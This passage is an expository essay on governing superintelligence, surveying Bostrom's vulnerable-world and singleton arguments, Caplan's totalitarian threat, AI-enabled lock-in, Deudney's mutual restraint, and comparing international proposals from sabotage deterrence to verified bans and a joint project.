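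A black ball would be so dangerous because no state can reliably stop all its citizens from doing terrible things, no world body can reliably stop states, and some of the world's billions of people will want to do harm. Bostrom considers much stronger policing, including constant surveillance of everyone, to stop individuals, and much stronger global governance to stop states. He doesn't claim that the urn definitely contains a black ball, and he accepts that such powers could lead to tyranny.

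As long as only states and large companies can afford to build superintelligence, the race is mainly a problem between them, and it calls for stronger governance among those few powerful actors. Mass surveillance would become relevant only if superintelligence became cheap to build, or if a superintelligence discovered another weapon that was easy to make.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, write that if the risk of a catastrophic failure to cooperate grows, it might make sense to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. They also mention gradually improving existing international institutions. Stabilising the world might mean centralising control of a dangerous technology, which would need an authority that decides what everyone may do. It might also mean just monitoring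 the technology well enough to stop an attack in time, which might need only inspectors and somebody able to act on their warnings.

The main argument against a singleton is that a bad one might never end, because it would have no outside rivals. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger, though a bad one could abolish them.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a historical case for the same worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, and China after Mao, because their successors were less committed to the old methods. Both countries also had richer and freer neighbours, which made it harder to believe their system was best. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance or longer-lived rulers could prevent succession from weakening it. Caplan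 guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would appear within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

Two dictatorships are a small sample, and neither ruled the world, so they can't show how long a world dictatorship would last. But both depended on people who could die, lose faith or change their minds, and AI could remove that weakness.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could let an institution preserve its aims for millions of years, perhaps much longer. The institution could store an exact record of its aims in many places, compare the copies to correct errors, and use AI systems to apply those aims to new situations. Human successors reinterpret a constitution, but a machine could keep consulting the same version of the founders' values. The paper argues that this is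 possible, not that it will happen, and the method requires AI systems that reliably do what their makers intended.

The choice between one world authority and many powers depends partly on whether a good authority stays good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world of many powers has a 0.5% chance each year of destroying itself. A single authority removes this danger but has a 20% chance of being permanently bad from the start, which would be as great a disaster as destruction. The single authority is then safer only over periods longer than about 45 years. If a good authority also has a 0.5% chance each year of turning permanently bad, it is never the safer choice.

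### Restraint without a world state

The political theorist Daniel Deudney has long argued that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody restrains the strong, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. His book *Bounding Power* (2007) describes an alternative in which powers restrain each other, as the branches of a republic do. States can restrain each other in the same way through arms control, without setting up a world state that could dominate them all.

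Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to superintelligence in a 2024 essay. Katzke and Futerman, who cite it, doubt that any constitution could contain a power as great as superintelligence. If none could, they think the best available result might be an enlightened despot. If so, checks and balances would have to work before anybody built superintelligence, while the states involved could still restrain each other.

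That favours inspections over a joint project. The Council's vetoes may be worth keeping for the same reason, even though they make cheating easier. Without the vetoes, inspectors could enter any American or Chinese site, but the body that sent them would have authority over the world's two strongest states.

The proposals differ most in what happens to a state that refuses:

| Proposal | Who decides? | Who inspects? | Who enforces? | What happens to a state that refuses? |
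|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state for itself | Spies, and inspectors if rivals admit them | Each state, by sabotage | Rivals attack its project |
| Resilience | Each state for itself | Each state's own intelligence services | Nobody | It goes on building |
| Treaty with little force | The states that sign | Satellites, outside auditors and whistleblowers | Mainly the fear of a new race | Others may start racing again |
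| Verified worldwide ban | The United States and China together | Technical staff and both countries' spies | Any member, by force if necessary | It loses advanced chips and risks attack |
| Joint project | The project's members | The members | The members, against outside projects | They stop it from building its own |

Resilience and deterrence by sabotage leave rival powers in place and need no central body, though deterrence would work much better with inspections. A treaty backed by little force needs only limited inspection powers, but it may not stop a government that doubts the danger. A worldwide ban needs broader inspection powers and a credible threat of force against countries that never agreed to it. Even so, several governments could share those powers, and none of them would need to control a superintelligence.

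Of the five, only the joint project clearly needs a central authority. It is also the most likely to become a singleton, because it would control the machine as well as the rules.

The power needed to enforce a ban also depends on when the ban begins. While only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, inspectors could concentrate on a few hundred buildings and several thousand researchers. If training such a system ever became cheap enough for a small business, inspectors would have to monitor a large part of the world's computers, and a limited inspectorate, intended to make a world authority unnecessary, would start to resemble one.
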